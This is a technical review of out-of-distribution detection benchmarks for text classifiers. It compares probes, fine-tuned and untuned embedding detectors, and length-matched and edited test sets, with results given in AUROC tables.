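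There is some evidence from images that a change in the data is easier to detect when it lowers accuracy more, although a large drop doesn't guarantee detection. In the 2026 version of *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, Long, Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise objects in five styles of picture and tested them on a sixth. When the sixth style was quick line drawings, accuracy was 14.5% and MSP detected the new pictures with an AUROC of 0.804. The figures were 21.9% and 0.762 for infographics, and 61.7% and 0.530 for clip art.

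In text, this link probably holds better for MSP than for perplexity. On IMDB→Yelp, for example, the classifier loses almost no accuracy, yet perplexity detects the Yelp reviews better than MSP does. A measure that predicts lost accuracy might therefore be of little use for predicting how well a perplexity-based detector works.

### The OOD Separability Probe

Long and colleagues built their OOD Separability Probe to judge whether a benchmark is a useful test. They take a trained image classifier, freeze the part that turns images into features, and train a linear classifier on those features to separate ID from OOD images. Training uses half of the OOD dataset and an equal number of ID images, and takes about ten minutes on one graphics processor. They define the separability of the two datasets as the probe's AUROC.

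A very high score suggests that the benchmark is too easy to help improve detectors. A very low score suggests that the classifier may not have learned to represent any difference between the OOD and ID images. The table compares the probe with the best of ten existing detectors on eight OOD datasets, using ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the ID set.

| OOD dataset | Probe | Best detector |
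|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 0.998 | 0.979 |
| Textures | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.987 | 0.862 |
| OpenImage-O | 0.971 | 0.938 |
| SSB-hard | 0.968 | 0.772 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.964 | 0.885 |
| NINCO | 0.936 | 0.852 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.665 | 0.589 |

Long and colleagues consider iNaturalist and Textures too easy. They would keep both as sanity checks, but think the near-perfect scores on them make strong detectors hard to compare. They think SSB-hard is more worthwhile because the probe shows a difference in the features that current detectors miss.

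The probe's ranking of the eight datasets largely agrees with the ranking by best detector score (the rank correlation, calculated from the table, is 0.83). But the probe score alone is not enough to identify which benchmarks are too easy. SSB-hard and ImageNet-R have nearly the same probe score, yet the best detector scores 0.11 higher on ImageNet-R. The judgment about iNaturalist and Textures is based as much on the detectors' near-perfect scores as on the probe's.

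A high probe score can also come from differences unrelated to the classes. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage, so its classes are unchanged, but the probe still scores 0.987 on it. Long and colleagues suggest that training on ImageNet may have made the classifier sensitive to factors unrelated to its classes. The text equivalent would be a sentiment classifier whose embeddings reveal whether a review contains capital letters.

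They tested the probe only on images, and name text sentiment as one area for future work. The method should carry over to text with few changes, using a linear probe trained on the embeddings of a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Comparing the probe's AUROC with a word-count oracle's on the same dataset pair would show how many of the surface differences remain in the embeddings.

### A fingerprint for leaked classes

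*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) also compares a supervised probe with ordinary detectors, but looks for a different fault. A detector tested on scanned documents, with memos as the OOD class, had an AUROC of 0.326. The underlying model had been trained on memos, and the reference documents used to define normal inputs also included memos, so the detector correctly treated them as in-distribution. Removing memos from the training data and retraining the model raised the AUROC to 0.911.

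When memos leak into the training data, the model learns to group them together. A supervised probe can then separate them from the other documents almost perfectly, but detectors fitted to data that includes memos do badly. The rule flags a benchmark when the probe's AUROC is at least 0.95 and the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors scores below 0.65.

| Setting | Supervised probe | Best detector | Likely explanation |
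|---|---|---|---|
| Memos, included in training | 1.000 | 0.634 | Leak |
| Memos, removed from training | 0.985 | 0.937 | New class that detectors can find |
| Newsgroup on Mac hardware, withheld from 20 Newsgroups | 0.882 | 0.595 | New class that is hard to find |
| SST-2→20 Newsgroups | 0.994 | 0.927 | Easily separated pair |

The rule can't find easy pairs. When length or wording separates the two datasets, the probe and the detectors usually both score well, so the second condition fails and a trivial benchmark can pass the check.

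Balachandran tested the rule on 52 image settings after deliberately introducing leaks into 20 of them. It caught 18 of the leaks and raised one false alarm among the 32 clean settings. The false alarm was for a pair of image datasets with closely related classes, on which detectors do poorly even without a leak. He considers refitting the detector without the suspect class more reliable. In all 20 matched cases, this raised the best detector's score from between 0.25 and 0.78 to at least 0.81.

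Different-source pairs are unlikely to contain this leak, because the OOD dataset isn't used in training. The rule flagged none of his three pairs with SST-2 as the ID set. The risk is greater for same-source pairs, where a researcher might label one newsgroup as OOD but forget to remove its posts from the training set.

His experiments also show that an overlap measure can miss a leak. He tried an index based on the share of each OOD example's 50 nearest neighbours that belong to the ID set. It distinguished leaked from clean settings with an AUROC of 0.52, about chance. Leaked classes form separate clusters, so their closest neighbours are mostly members of the same class, whether or not the detector was fitted to them.

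### Overlap compared with detection scores

Testing whether overlap predicts how well a detector will do on text would require an overlap measure and a detection AUROC for many dataset pairs, not just correlations between overlap and lost accuracy. Balachandran reports MMD and AUROC for three pairs, using RoBERTa as the classifier and a separate, frozen model to compute MMD.

| Pair (ID→OOD) | MMD² | Supervised probe | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
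|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2→20 Newsgroups | 0.560 | 0.994 | 0.927 | 0.924 |
| SST-2→AG News | 0.400 | 0.972 | 0.940 | 0.928 |
| SST-2→MNLI | 0.143 | 0.913 | 0.898 | 0.883 |

The probe's scores follow the order of the MMD values, but the detectors' scores don't quite. Both detectors do slightly better on AG News than on 20 Newsgroups, though the difference is small compared with the variation between training runs. The Mahalanobis AUROC on 20 Newsgroups ranged from 0.883 to 0.955 over five runs. The probe's scores aren't an upper limit for the detectors, because the probe uses measurements of how the embedding changes when parts of the model are switched off, not the embedding itself.

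Six more pairs, five from scanned documents and one from photographs, bring the total to nine. Across all nine, the correlation between MMD² and the Mahalanobis AUROC, calculated from his figures, is about 0.24. With so few pairs and three kinds of data, this is weak evidence for or against a link between the two measures.

Balachandran retracts an earlier claim about overlap. He had reported that the gap between the probe and the best detector grows as the OOD data gets closer to the ID data, with a correlation of −0.79. But he had measured closeness by the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector, which was also one of the detectors used to calculate the gap. When he measured closeness by MMD instead, the correlation was −0.035. Comparing overlap with detection across text pairs would likewise require a measure of overlap that doesn't use the detector's own scores.

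## The same detectors on different-source and same-source pairs

Word counts and overlap measures describe only the datasets. To see how much a detector's score depends on the pair, researchers can keep the detector fixed and change only the datasets. Some drop on same-source pairs is expected, because withheld classes are often closer in subject to the ID classes than texts from another dataset are. The more informative results are the size of the drop and which detectors it affects.

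### An untuned model on nine pairs

Researchers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on the ID set and then build the detector from its embeddings. Uppaal and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning helps. They used RoBERTa without fine-tuning it and represented each text by the embedding of the special token at its start. They then computed nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores, using the ID training texts only as reference points.

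For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model for ten epochs (passes through the training data) in three ways. One used the standard classification loss. Another used the same loss after extra language-model training on the ID texts. The last added a contrastive loss, which pulls texts of the same class together and pushes texts of different classes apart. The three gave similar results on most different-source pairs, so the table shows results only for the standard loss. Each cell gives the AUROC, with FPR95 in brackets.

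| Pair (ID→OOD) | Nearest neighbour, untuned | Nearest neighbour, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis, untuned | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups→SST-2 | 1.000 (0%) | 0.973 (15.5%) | 1.000 (0%) | 0.981 (8.7%) |
| 20 Newsgroups→MNLI | 1.000 (0%) | 0.954 (26.3%) | 1.000 (0%) | 0.968 (16.6%) |
| 20 Newsgroups→RTE | 1.000 (0%) | 0.922 (41.0%) | 1.000 (0%) | 0.945 (28.5%) |
| 20 Newsgroups→IMDB | 0.988 (1.9%) | 0.951 (29.2%) | 0.990 (1.2%) | 0.961 (20.6%) |
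| 20 Newsgroups→Multi30k | 1.000 (0%) | 0.949 (26.4%) | 1.000 (0%) | 0.962 (17.5%) |
| 20 Newsgroups→News Category | 1.000 (0%) | 0.939 (33.9%) | 1.000 (0%) | 0.957 (23.4%) |
| 20 Newsgroups→CLINC150 | 1.000 (0%) | 0.953 (24.7%) | 1.000 (0%) | 0.964 (18.9%) |
| IMDB→SST-2 | 0.967 (21.0%) | 0.865 (74.1%) | 0.996 (0.4%) | 0.893 (61.8%) |
| News Category, split by class | 0.816 (84.5%) | 0.925 (46.5%) | 0.550 (93.9%) | 0.877 (46.7%) |

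The untuned model beats the fine-tuned one on all eight different-source pairs, and it is perfect or nearly perfect whenever newsgroup posts are the ID set. On the News Category split, the only pair where fine-tuning helps, the untuned model accepts most of the OOD stories as ID, and its Mahalanobis score performs close to chance.

Two rows use News Category stories as the OOD texts. The untuned detectors flag these stories perfectly when the reference texts are newsgroup posts, but poorly when the reference texts are other News Category stories. Uppaal and colleagues put similar classes, such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture", on the same side of the split, so overlapping labels don't explain the poor detection. The OOD side includes sports, science, travel and food.

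The fine-tuned figures in the last row need a small correction. The main results list identical numbers for the standard and contrastive losses, so one row is probably a copying error. The epoch-by-epoch results give 0.924 and 0.887 for the standard loss, which doesn't change the conclusion.

### Perfect detection at chance accuracy

The untuned model sorts newsgroup posts into their 20 classes with an accuracy of 0.053, barely above the 0.05 expected from guessing. It still detects out-of-distribution text perfectly on six of the seven newsgroup pairs.

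This accuracy comes from an output layer with random weights, so it doesn't prove that the embeddings lack information about the classes. They do contain some, because when Uppaal and colleagues trained only the output layer, the best version reached 61% accuracy after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning.

The scores themselves are better evidence that detection didn't depend on the classes. The nearest-neighbour score uses no labels. The Mahalanobis score uses labels to compute a mean embedding for each class, but the 20 means are only 1.5° apart on average, while a typical post is 4.3° from its own class mean. The score therefore effectively measures the distance to a single cluster of newsgroup posts.

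A perfect score on 20 Newsgroups→SST-2 therefore can't show that a detector recognises an unknown class, since it could get that score by recognising newsgroup posts in general. The same approach fails on the News Category split because both halves occupy the same region of the embedding space. The nearest-neighbour score does better there than the Mahalanobis score, perhaps because it compares a story with individual stories rather than with class means. The class means are again nearly useless because they lie only 3.1° apart, while a typical story is 9.2° from the mean of its own class.

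### Domain clusters and the shortcut explanation

Uppaal and colleagues attribute their results to how the embeddings cluster by domain. Before fine-tuning, newsgroup posts, SST-2 reviews and RTE sentence pairs form separate clusters in plots of the embeddings. This is consistent with earlier work by Aharoni and Goldberg, who found that pretrained models group texts by domain without being trained to. Fine-tuning splits the newsgroup cluster into class clusters. OOD texts then land between the classes they most resemble, where a distance score is less able to separate them from ID texts.

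This explanation is compatible with the idea that detectors rely on shortcuts. Domain clusters show where the texts lie in the embedding space, and shortcuts may be why they lie there. Newsgroup posts, for example, might cluster because of their subjects, their length or the header lines at the top. The clusters would be evidence against shortcuts only if they stayed apart after differences in length, layout and style were removed, which Uppaal and colleagues didn't try.

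They cut texts at 256 tokens, and both newsgroup posts and IMDB reviews often reach that limit. Length can therefore do little to separate this pair, yet the untuned detectors score 0.988 and 0.990. The detectors can still use layout and vocabulary as cues.

The choice of embedding also matters less before fine-tuning than after it. With the untuned model, averaging all the token vectors gave almost the same results as using the start token alone. In the 2022 work on holistic sentence embeddings, however, averaging across tokens and layers clearly helped the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning may remove information from the start token that the other tokens and earlier layers keep.

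### A trade-off across eight pairs

Seven of the eight different-source pairs above share one ID set. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests the effect of fine-tuning on a more varied selection. The paper, from the same group as the holistic embeddings, uses four pairs dominated by background shift and four dominated by semantic shift. The background-shift pairs match film reviews with film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB) and toxic comments with toxic comments (tweets, and Wikipedia comments from a collection called Jigsaw), with each dataset serving once as ID and once as OOD. The semantic-shift pairs withhold classes from two news datasets and from two datasets of requests to dialogue systems, ROSTD and CLINC.

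The table gives FPR95 in per cent, averaged over five training runs. Lower is better. GNOME, the paper's own method, measures a text's Mahalanobis distance in both the untuned and the fine-tuned model. From each distance it subtracts the average for ID validation texts, then divides by their standard deviation, and it takes the mean of the two results.

| Pair | Average lengths (ID / OOD) | MSP | Perplexity | Mahalanobis, untuned | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | GNOME |
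|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2→IMDB | 19 / 230 | 90.5 | 64.7 | 0.0 | 91.3 | 0.0 |
| IMDB→SST-2 | 230 / 19 | 79.2 | 7.3 | 1.5 | 47.8 | 8.2 |
| Twitter→Jigsaw | 17 / 68 | 89.8 | 94.5 | 44.4 | 88.5 | 53.4 |
| Jigsaw→Twitter | 68 / 17 | 96.3 | 96.8 | 73.7 | 96.3 | 85.9 |
| News Category, split | 30 / 29 | 72.2 | 93.5 | 90.1 | 58.2 | 64.8 |
| AG News, split | 23 / 21 | 85.1 | 95.8 | 87.6 | 64.1 | 63.3 |
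| ROSTD, split | 7 / 7 | 51.2 | 87.0 | 31.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| CLINC, split | 8 / 9 | 19.1 | 97.4 | 73.3 | 12.3 | 14.9 |

The Mahalanobis detector does better without fine-tuning on all four background pairs and better with fine-tuning on all four semantic pairs. Fine-tuning makes the largest difference on SST-2→IMDB, where it raises the share of IMDB reviews that the detector wrongly accepts from almost none to 91%.

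The choice of pairs therefore decides which version looks better overall. Averaged over the eight pairs, the untuned detector does better, at 50.3% against 57.4% for the fine-tuned one (lower is better). If the benchmark had contained three background pairs and five semantic ones, each with the average score of its type, the fine-tuned detector would have done better, at 51.5% against 55.4%. GNOME has the best average of all the methods, at 36.5%, though it isn't the best on any single pair.

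Chen and colleagues link the loss on background pairs to surface properties of text. They point out that length alone can distinguish IMDB reviews from SST-2 reviews. While fine-tuning RoBERTa on SST-2, they repeatedly trained probes on its embeddings to predict sentence length and whether someone had swapped two neighbouring words. Both the probes and the detection of IMDB reviews became less accurate as training went on.

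Many things change during fine-tuning, so the parallel decline doesn't show that the loss of length information caused the worse detection. In a more direct test of the cause, the group tried three training methods designed to preserve pretrained features. The most effective trains the output layer alone before fine-tuning the whole model. It cut the average FPR95 on background pairs from 81% to 60%, still double the untuned model's 30%, and raised it on semantic pairs from 34% to 42%. These results support the claim that detectors of background shift rely on features that fine-tuning damages, but they don't show that length is the important one.

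The results partly track the difference in average length. The untuned detector is almost perfect on the film reviews, where the texts in one set average twelve times the length of those in the other, and much weaker on the toxic comments, where the ratio is four. But it also scores an AUROC of 0.952 on the ROSTD split, where both sides average seven words, and performs far worse on the two news splits, whose sides are also nearly equal in length. The untuned detector can therefore sometimes separate two sets that share a source.

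The trade-off also appeared with two other models, uncased BERT and a larger version of RoBERTa. On background pairs, untuned uncased BERT wrongly accepted 61% of OOD texts, against 30% for the original RoBERTa. Chen and colleagues attribute this gap to RoBERTa's more varied training data. Uncased BERT also never receives capital letters or spacing, which might contribute. That can't be the whole reason, though, because the larger RoBERTa receives both and still accepted 59%.

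### Eight detectors, several rankings

Most users already have a fine-tuned classifier and want a detector they can add without retraining it. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran, Baran and colleagues, 2023) compares eight such methods on RoBERTa classifiers, each trained five times. The eight include MSP, the nearest-neighbour score, the energy score and ViM. The energy score combines all of the classifier's raw outputs instead of using only its highest probability, and ViM combines the raw outputs with the embedding.

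The table shows AUROCs for these four methods. The news classifier was trained on short headlines from seven classes, and the OOD texts in the first row are headlines from ten other classes.

| Pair (ID→OOD) | Average words (ID / OOD) | MSP | Energy | Nearest neighbour | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines→other headline classes | 10 / 10 | 0.742 | 0.776 | 0.801 | 0.799 |
| Headlines→SST-2 | 10 / 10 | 0.842 | 0.926 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
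| Headlines→tweets | 10 / 30 | 0.748 | 0.848 | 0.929 | 0.892 |
| Headlines→Yelp | 10 / 133 | 0.953 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.929 |
| Headlines→IMDB | 10 / 231 | 0.966 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.906 |
| Newsgroups on computers→politics | 219 / 407 | 0.915 | 0.963 | 0.970 | 0.986 |
| IMDB→Yelp | 231 / 133 | 0.760 | 0.749 | 0.975 | 0.984 |
| SST-2→IMDB | 10 / 231 | 0.832 | 0.827 | 0.872 | 0.839 |

ViM is the best of the four detectors on computers→politics and the worst on headlines→IMDB. Baran and colleagues report that on headlines→IMDB, ViM wrongly accepts 86.5% of the reviews when it accepts 95% of the headlines, compared with 19.6% for MSP and 0.2% for the nearest-neighbour score. They suspect that ViM fails when a model is trained on short texts and then tested on long ones. If so, a large difference in length can hurt a detector as well as help it. A researcher who tested ViM only on this pair would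 reject a method that is best on all six of the paper's newsgroup splits.

The energy score beats MSP on every pair in the table where the classes change, and falls slightly behind it on the two review pairs, where they don't. DICE, which computes the classifier's output from a selected subset of its weights, scores 0.846 on IMDB→SST-2, about level with MSP. On Yelp→IMDB it scores 0.268, compared with 0.795 for MSP.

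The newsgroup splits also suggest that same-source pairs aren't always hard. Baran and colleagues trained classifiers on one of three areas (computers, politics or sports) and treated the other two as OOD. MSP scored 0.898 to 0.957 on these same-source pairs, but 0.757 to 0.916 on the six pairs formed from SST-2, IMDB and Yelp. The review datasets share sentiment classes, so a sentiment classifier is likely to stay confident on reviews from another dataset. Computers and politics are also much further apart in subject than many pairs of headline classes, and long posts contain more evidence than ten-word headlines. The paper doesn't mention removing headers, so addresses and organisation names may help too.

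The results also depend on which layer the embedding comes from. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) computes three distance-based scores at every layer of a model fine-tuned on SST-2. The best layer varies with the OOD dataset, and it is rarely the last layer, which is the usual choice. A developer who doesn't know what the OOD texts will look like can't pick the best layer in advance, so the paper combines the scores from all layers using only ID data. Its benchmark has more than 186 pairs in four languages, with up to 150 classes.

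In Uppaal and colleagues' experiments, even the ranking of the training methods depends on the dataset pair and on when training stops. After one epoch, the contrastive loss gives the best Mahalanobis AUROC of the three methods on 20 Newsgroups→RTE (0.970) and the worst on IMDB→SST-2 (0.930). On IMDB→SST-2, the standard loss trails extra pretraining at the first epoch (0.951 to 0.966) but leads it at the tenth (0.893 to 0.877). Colombo and colleagues warned in 2022 that most comparisons use a single trained model, so the conclusions may hold only for that model. When they varied the random seed and the stopping point, some earlier methods performed within the same range.

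### Same pair, different scores

Papers that name the same dataset pair and detector can report scores that differ by more than the gap between two methods. On IMDB→SST-2, a nearest-neighbour detector on fine-tuned RoBERTa scores 0.865 in Uppaal et al., 0.861 in Chen et al. and 0.978 in Baran et al.

The texts may be part of the reason. The SST-2 texts used by Baran and colleagues average 9.5 words, about half the length of the standard test sentences, which suggests that they come from the larger release, with its many sentence fragments. Fragments should be easier than whole sentences to tell from full-length film reviews. Baran and colleagues also trained for up to 100 epochs with early stopping, while the other two papers used ten and five epochs.

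Perplexity shows a similar gap. On SST-2→IMDB, GPT-2 fine-tuned on the ID set scored 0.979 in Arora et al.'s experiments and 0.797 in Chen et al.'s. A result reported only as "SST-2 against IMDB" leaves out details that can matter as much as the choice of detector.

### Scores on the standard suite

Chen and colleagues also ran their detectors on part of the standard suite. The ID sets were SST-2 and 20 Newsgroups, and the OOD texts for each came from TREC-10, WMT16, Multi30k, RTE, SNLI and the other ID set. The table gives the FPR95 averaged over the OOD sets. The margin loss is a contrastive training method that Zhou and colleagues introduced along with the suite.

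| Detector | SST-2 as ID set | 20 Newsgroups as ID set |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned with margin loss | 29.4% | 18.5% |
| Mahalanobis, untuned | 35.8% | 0.01% |
| GNOME | 26.0% | 0.01% |

The untuned model is again nearly perfect when 20 Newsgroups is the ID set, but with SST-2 it misclassifies more than a third of the OOD texts as ID. The finding that untuned models detect other domains almost perfectly therefore depends heavily on the ID set. All six sets paired with 20 Newsgroups have much shorter texts and lack its e-mail format. Five of the six sets paired with SST-2 have average text lengths within a factor of 2.5 of SST-2's.

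Researchers still use the suite. In 2026, Balachandran's Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of 0.927 on SST-2→20 Newsgroups, lower than the 0.9999 that the averaged embedding reached in 2022. The difference is probably because the two detectors used different embeddings.

Nearly all of these figures come from RoBERTa or BERT, which are small by current standards. Baran and colleagues list large language models as an obvious next test. Larger models might not score better on the suite, since the larger RoBERTa did worse than the smaller one on background pairs. TAD-Bench compares newer embedding models, but on other datasets, so its scores can't be compared with those in the table.

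### What changes when the pair changes

Replacing 20 Newsgroups→SST-2 with the News Category split changes the length ratio from about 15 to about 1. It also removes the differences in layout, writing style and period, makes the subjects more similar, and uses a different ID set with more training texts. The untuned detector's AUROC falls from 1.000 to 0.816 or 0.550, but we can't tell from this comparison how much each change contributes to the fall.

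The tests with headlines as ID data partly control for length. SST-2 texts and headlines from withheld classes both average about ten words, as do the ID headlines, and both tests use the same classifier and detector. The nearest-neighbour detector scores 0.964 on SST-2 and 0.801 on the withheld classes, and a difference in average length can't explain that gap. Baran and colleagues attribute the lower score on SST-2, compared with IMDB and Yelp, to the small number of words in each text, but the absence of a length cue would explain it equally well.

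SST-2 texts still differ from the headlines in that they are about films and, in the usual release, have no capital letters. The missing capitals alone could help a detector that had learned nothing about subjects. Tweets are three times as long as headlines but harder to flag than SST-2 texts. Since the topics of tweets resemble those of the news, this suggests that subject matters. But tweets also differ from headlines in style, and no choice of existing datasets changes one of these properties while keeping the others fixed.

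## Experiments that match or alter length and wording

Two existing datasets usually differ in several ways at once. To isolate one cue, researchers can compare only texts that match on that cue, or edit the texts.

### Comparing only texts of similar length

Saghir takes the first approach with four datasets, each split into normal texts (ID) and abnormal ones (OOD). The abnormal texts are toxic messages to a chatbot, jailbreak prompts (which try to make a language model break its rules), hate-speech tweets and spam text messages. The toxic, jailbreak and spam texts average 2.3 to 3.3 times the length of the normal ones, while the hate-speech tweets are as long as other tweets.

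Length matching works as follows:

1. Pool the ID and OOD texts, sort them by token count, and cut the range into up to ten bins that hold roughly equal numbers of texts.
2. Discard any bin that contains only ID texts or only OOD texts.
3. From each remaining bin, draw equal numbers of ID and OOD texts at random.
4. Compute one AUROC over all the texts drawn, then repeat with other random draws and average the results. Saghir uses five draws.

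The detector and its scores stay the same throughout. Only the set of texts changes.

For example, a benchmark might have 100 ID texts (80 short, 20 long) and 100 OOD texts (20 short, 80 long). A detector that flags long texts as OOD gets an AUROC of 0.80, counting ties as half. Matching the two sets by length keeps 20 short and 20 long texts from each, which lowers the detector's AUROC to 0.50 but discards 60% of the texts.

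Saghir ran four detectors on the internal representations of Qwen3-0.6B. Three are adapted from other papers. CED-1C compares a text's distance from the normal texts with the distances of its nearest normal neighbours. Input-D²H measures how spread out the tokens' representations are and how much they drift between layers. Input-TV measures how much a text's distance from the normal texts fluctuates between layers. The fourth, trajectory radius, is Saghir's own distance score. Each cell gives the AUROC before and after matching.

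| Detector | Toxic chat | Jailbreak prompts | Hate speech | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CED-1C | 0.566 / 0.520 | 0.839 / 0.626 | 0.561 / 0.573 | 0.890 / 0.828 |
| Input-D²H | 0.678 / 0.504 | 0.836 / 0.455 | 0.551 / 0.514 | 0.919 / 0.530 |
| Input-TV | 0.311 / 0.411 | 0.300 / 0.533 | 0.395 / 0.415 | 0.528 / 0.805 |
| Trajectory radius | 0.419 / 0.420 | 0.765 / 0.850 | 0.379 / 0.395 | 0.828 / 0.848 |

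Input-D²H is the best of the four detectors on spam before matching and the worst afterwards, when it scores barely above chance. Input-TV improves from 0.528 to 0.805. A difference in length can therefore hide a useful signal as well as create a false one, and a researcher who tested only on the raw data would have picked the wrong detector.

The hate-speech column serves as a check on the method because the lengths there were already equal. No score in that column changes by more than 0.04, while the largest changes on the other three datasets are between 0.17 and 0.39.

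Length matching hardly changes how well trajectory radius performs, except on jailbreak prompts, where it improves. Part of the reason is that Saghir chose its nine features from 21 candidates by how well they separated these same datasets after length matching. On held-out texts, its AUROC after matching is lower, at 0.742 for spam and 0.657 for jailbreak prompts, and the jailbreak figure comes from only 18 texts of each kind.

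### What length matching leaves open

Saghir cautions that matching changes the sample and is not a causal test of length. For trajectory radius, matching kept 91% of the hate-speech data but only 43% of the jailbreak data and 30% of the spam. The remaining spam is about as long as ordinary messages and may be unusual in other ways. A fall in AUROC after matching could mean that the detector relied on length, or that the remaining texts are harder for some other reason.

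Texts in the same bin can also differ slightly in length. Saghir varied the number of bins from 5 to 20 and found that trajectory radius changed by at most 0.021.

The benign and jailbreak prompts come from different sources. Choosing prompts of equal length leaves other differences between those sources, such as wording and layout, uncontrolled.

Saghir tests no pair from the standard suite, where matching would leave too few texts. If text lengths have the spreads assumed earlier (0.6 for SST-2 and 0.9 for 20 Newsgroups, in log units), exact matching would keep only about 7% of each set, or about 125 reviews and 125 posts. These would be the longest film reviews and the shortest newsgroup posts, so they would represent neither dataset well.

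*Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) trims the human and machine versions of each text to the same number of tokens, which keeps every pair but alters the texts. With newsgroup posts, a researcher would still have to strip the headers before trimming them.

### Topics that detectors still separate at equal length

Saghir also ran an ordinary nearest-neighbour detector on six datasets matched for length by word count. The detector averages Qwen3-0.6B's final-layer token vectors for each text and compares the result with the averages for ID texts. Most of the OOD texts belong to withheld classes of the same dataset as the ID texts.

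| Dataset | ID texts | OOD texts | Nearest neighbour | Trajectory radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | Supported requests to a dialogue system | Unsupported requests | 0.921 | 0.640 |
| AG News | World news | Sports news | 0.904 | 0.681 |
| SNIPS | Five kinds of request | Two other kinds | 0.806 | 0.509 |
| CLINC150 | Supported requests | Unsupported requests | 0.668 | 0.504 |
| News Category | Five largest classes | All other classes | 0.638 | 0.510 |
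| Banking77 | 50 kinds of bank query | 27 other kinds | 0.573 | 0.529 |

A difference in length can't account for the 0.904 on AG News, but a difference in vocabulary could, since sports and world news use different words and Saghir doesn't match vocabulary. The scores fall roughly as the in-distribution and out-of-distribution texts become closer in subject, down to Banking77, where every text is a question to a bank. The table has no scores from before matching, so it doesn't show how much matching lowered them.

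Matching vocabulary would be harder to justify than matching length, because topic words can be legitimate evidence that a text belongs to an unfamiliar class. If only the sports stories that use the same words as world news were kept, they might hardly be about sport.

### Scores that still point the wrong way

Saghir also found that a score can rank texts backwards even when they are the same length. This happened with the tightly clustered hate-speech tweets described earlier and with toxic chat. On held-out conversations, a linear classifier trained with labels reached 0.656, while the distance score reached 0.457 on the same features.

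When texts are matched for length, an AUROC close to 0.5 can mean either that the features carry little information or that the score does not capture the information they carry. Training a classifier on the same features with labelled examples helps distinguish these cases.

Saghir then tested the reversal on new data, after fixing the features and the score's direction without looking at the test texts. On Civil Comments, a collection of online comments rated for toxicity, the AUROC was 0.496 on the raw data, which looks like chance. After matching, it was 0.467, with a 95% interval of 0.448 to 0.487, so matching made a weak reversal easier to see. On ironic tweets, with non-ironic ones as ID, the AUROC after matching was 0.435, while a classifier trained on labels reached 0.614. Length alone gave 0.500 on the matched tweets.

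Four other small language models, with 360 million to 4 billion parameters, gave results that agreed with Qwen3-0.6B's in nearly every comparison on the original four datasets. But the pattern isn't universal. In ten further evaluations on other datasets, five scores were clearly above chance and five were inconclusive. The toxic, hateful and ironic texts that produce reversals all come from the same kind of source as their normal counterparts, and Saghir does not identify what in the language makes them cluster so tightly.

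### Adding unfamiliar background to film reviews

Editing texts gives more control than selecting them, because the experimenter knows what has changed. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues first used artificial data to work out what to expect. Each "text" was a list of 200 numbers drawn from one of two bell-shaped distributions, one for each class. Some of the numbers, called semantic features, had different averages in the two classes, while the rest, called background features, had the same average in both.

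One experiment used data with known true probabilities to test ideal versions of two detectors: one that uses the classifier's confidence, like MSP, and one that uses the probability of the whole input, like perplexity. As the shift in background features grew, the input-probability detector improved, but the confidence detector couldn't, because an ideal classifier ignores those features. When the semantic features changed instead, the confidence detector generally did better, except when the change was so large that both detectors were nearly perfect or so small that both were near chance.

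They then did the same with real text, appending between 25 and 200 words of unrelated text to SST-2 film reviews. They added text from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to the ID versions and text from Civil Comments to the OOD versions. Both versions gained the same number of words, so length did little to distinguish them. Perplexity separated the two better as the appended text got longer, while MSP changed much less.

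The share of each text that is background helps explain the result. An SST-2 review averages 19 words, so 25 appended words make up 57% of the combined text, and 200 words make up 91%. Perplexity averages over all the words, so the difference between the two backgrounds affects the score more as the background's share grows. Averaging over more words also reduces random variation from one text to the next.

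Suppose a word from Civil Comments is on average 0.5 more surprising to the language model than a word from Wikitext, and the surprise of individual words varies independently with a standard deviation of 3. The AUROC would be about 0.67 with 25 appended words and about 0.94 with 200, even though the difference per word is the same. Making texts from the two datasets equally long therefore removes length as a cue, but long texts are still easier to tell apart than short ones.

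The experiment supports the claim that perplexity responds to background and MSP mostly doesn't, but it is weaker evidence about natural datasets. Few real film reviews end with 200 words on an unrelated subject, and online comments contain opinions, which could change a sentiment classifier's prediction for the combined text. Wikipedia and online comments also differ in vocabulary, formality and punctuation, so we can't tell which of these differences affected perplexity.

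In the reverse experiment, Arora and colleagues changed the classes instead of the background. They started with the 40 largest classes of News Category as ID data and moved them to the OOD side ten at a time. MSP improved as more classes moved, and it was more sensitive to the change than perplexity. All the texts came from the same news site, but each step also reduced the number of ID classes, which changed the classifier's task.

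### Stress tests that are obvious to a word counter

Arora and colleagues also used edited data that other researchers had built to expose weaknesses in models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The ID set was MNLI sentence pairs. In most of the tests, the OOD texts were produced by applying a fixed rule, so it is known how they were changed. The table compares perplexity and MSP with the word-count oracle.

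| Test | What is different about the OOD texts | Perplexity | MSP | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | Template sentences; the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it | 0.983 | 0.550 | 1.000 |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | 0.445 | 0.605 | 0.999 |
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the second sentence | 0.424 | 0.617 | 0.998 |
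| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence | 0.196 | 0.516 | 1.000 |
| Spelling error | A spelling mistake in one word of the first sentence | 0.439 | 0.577 | 0.984 |
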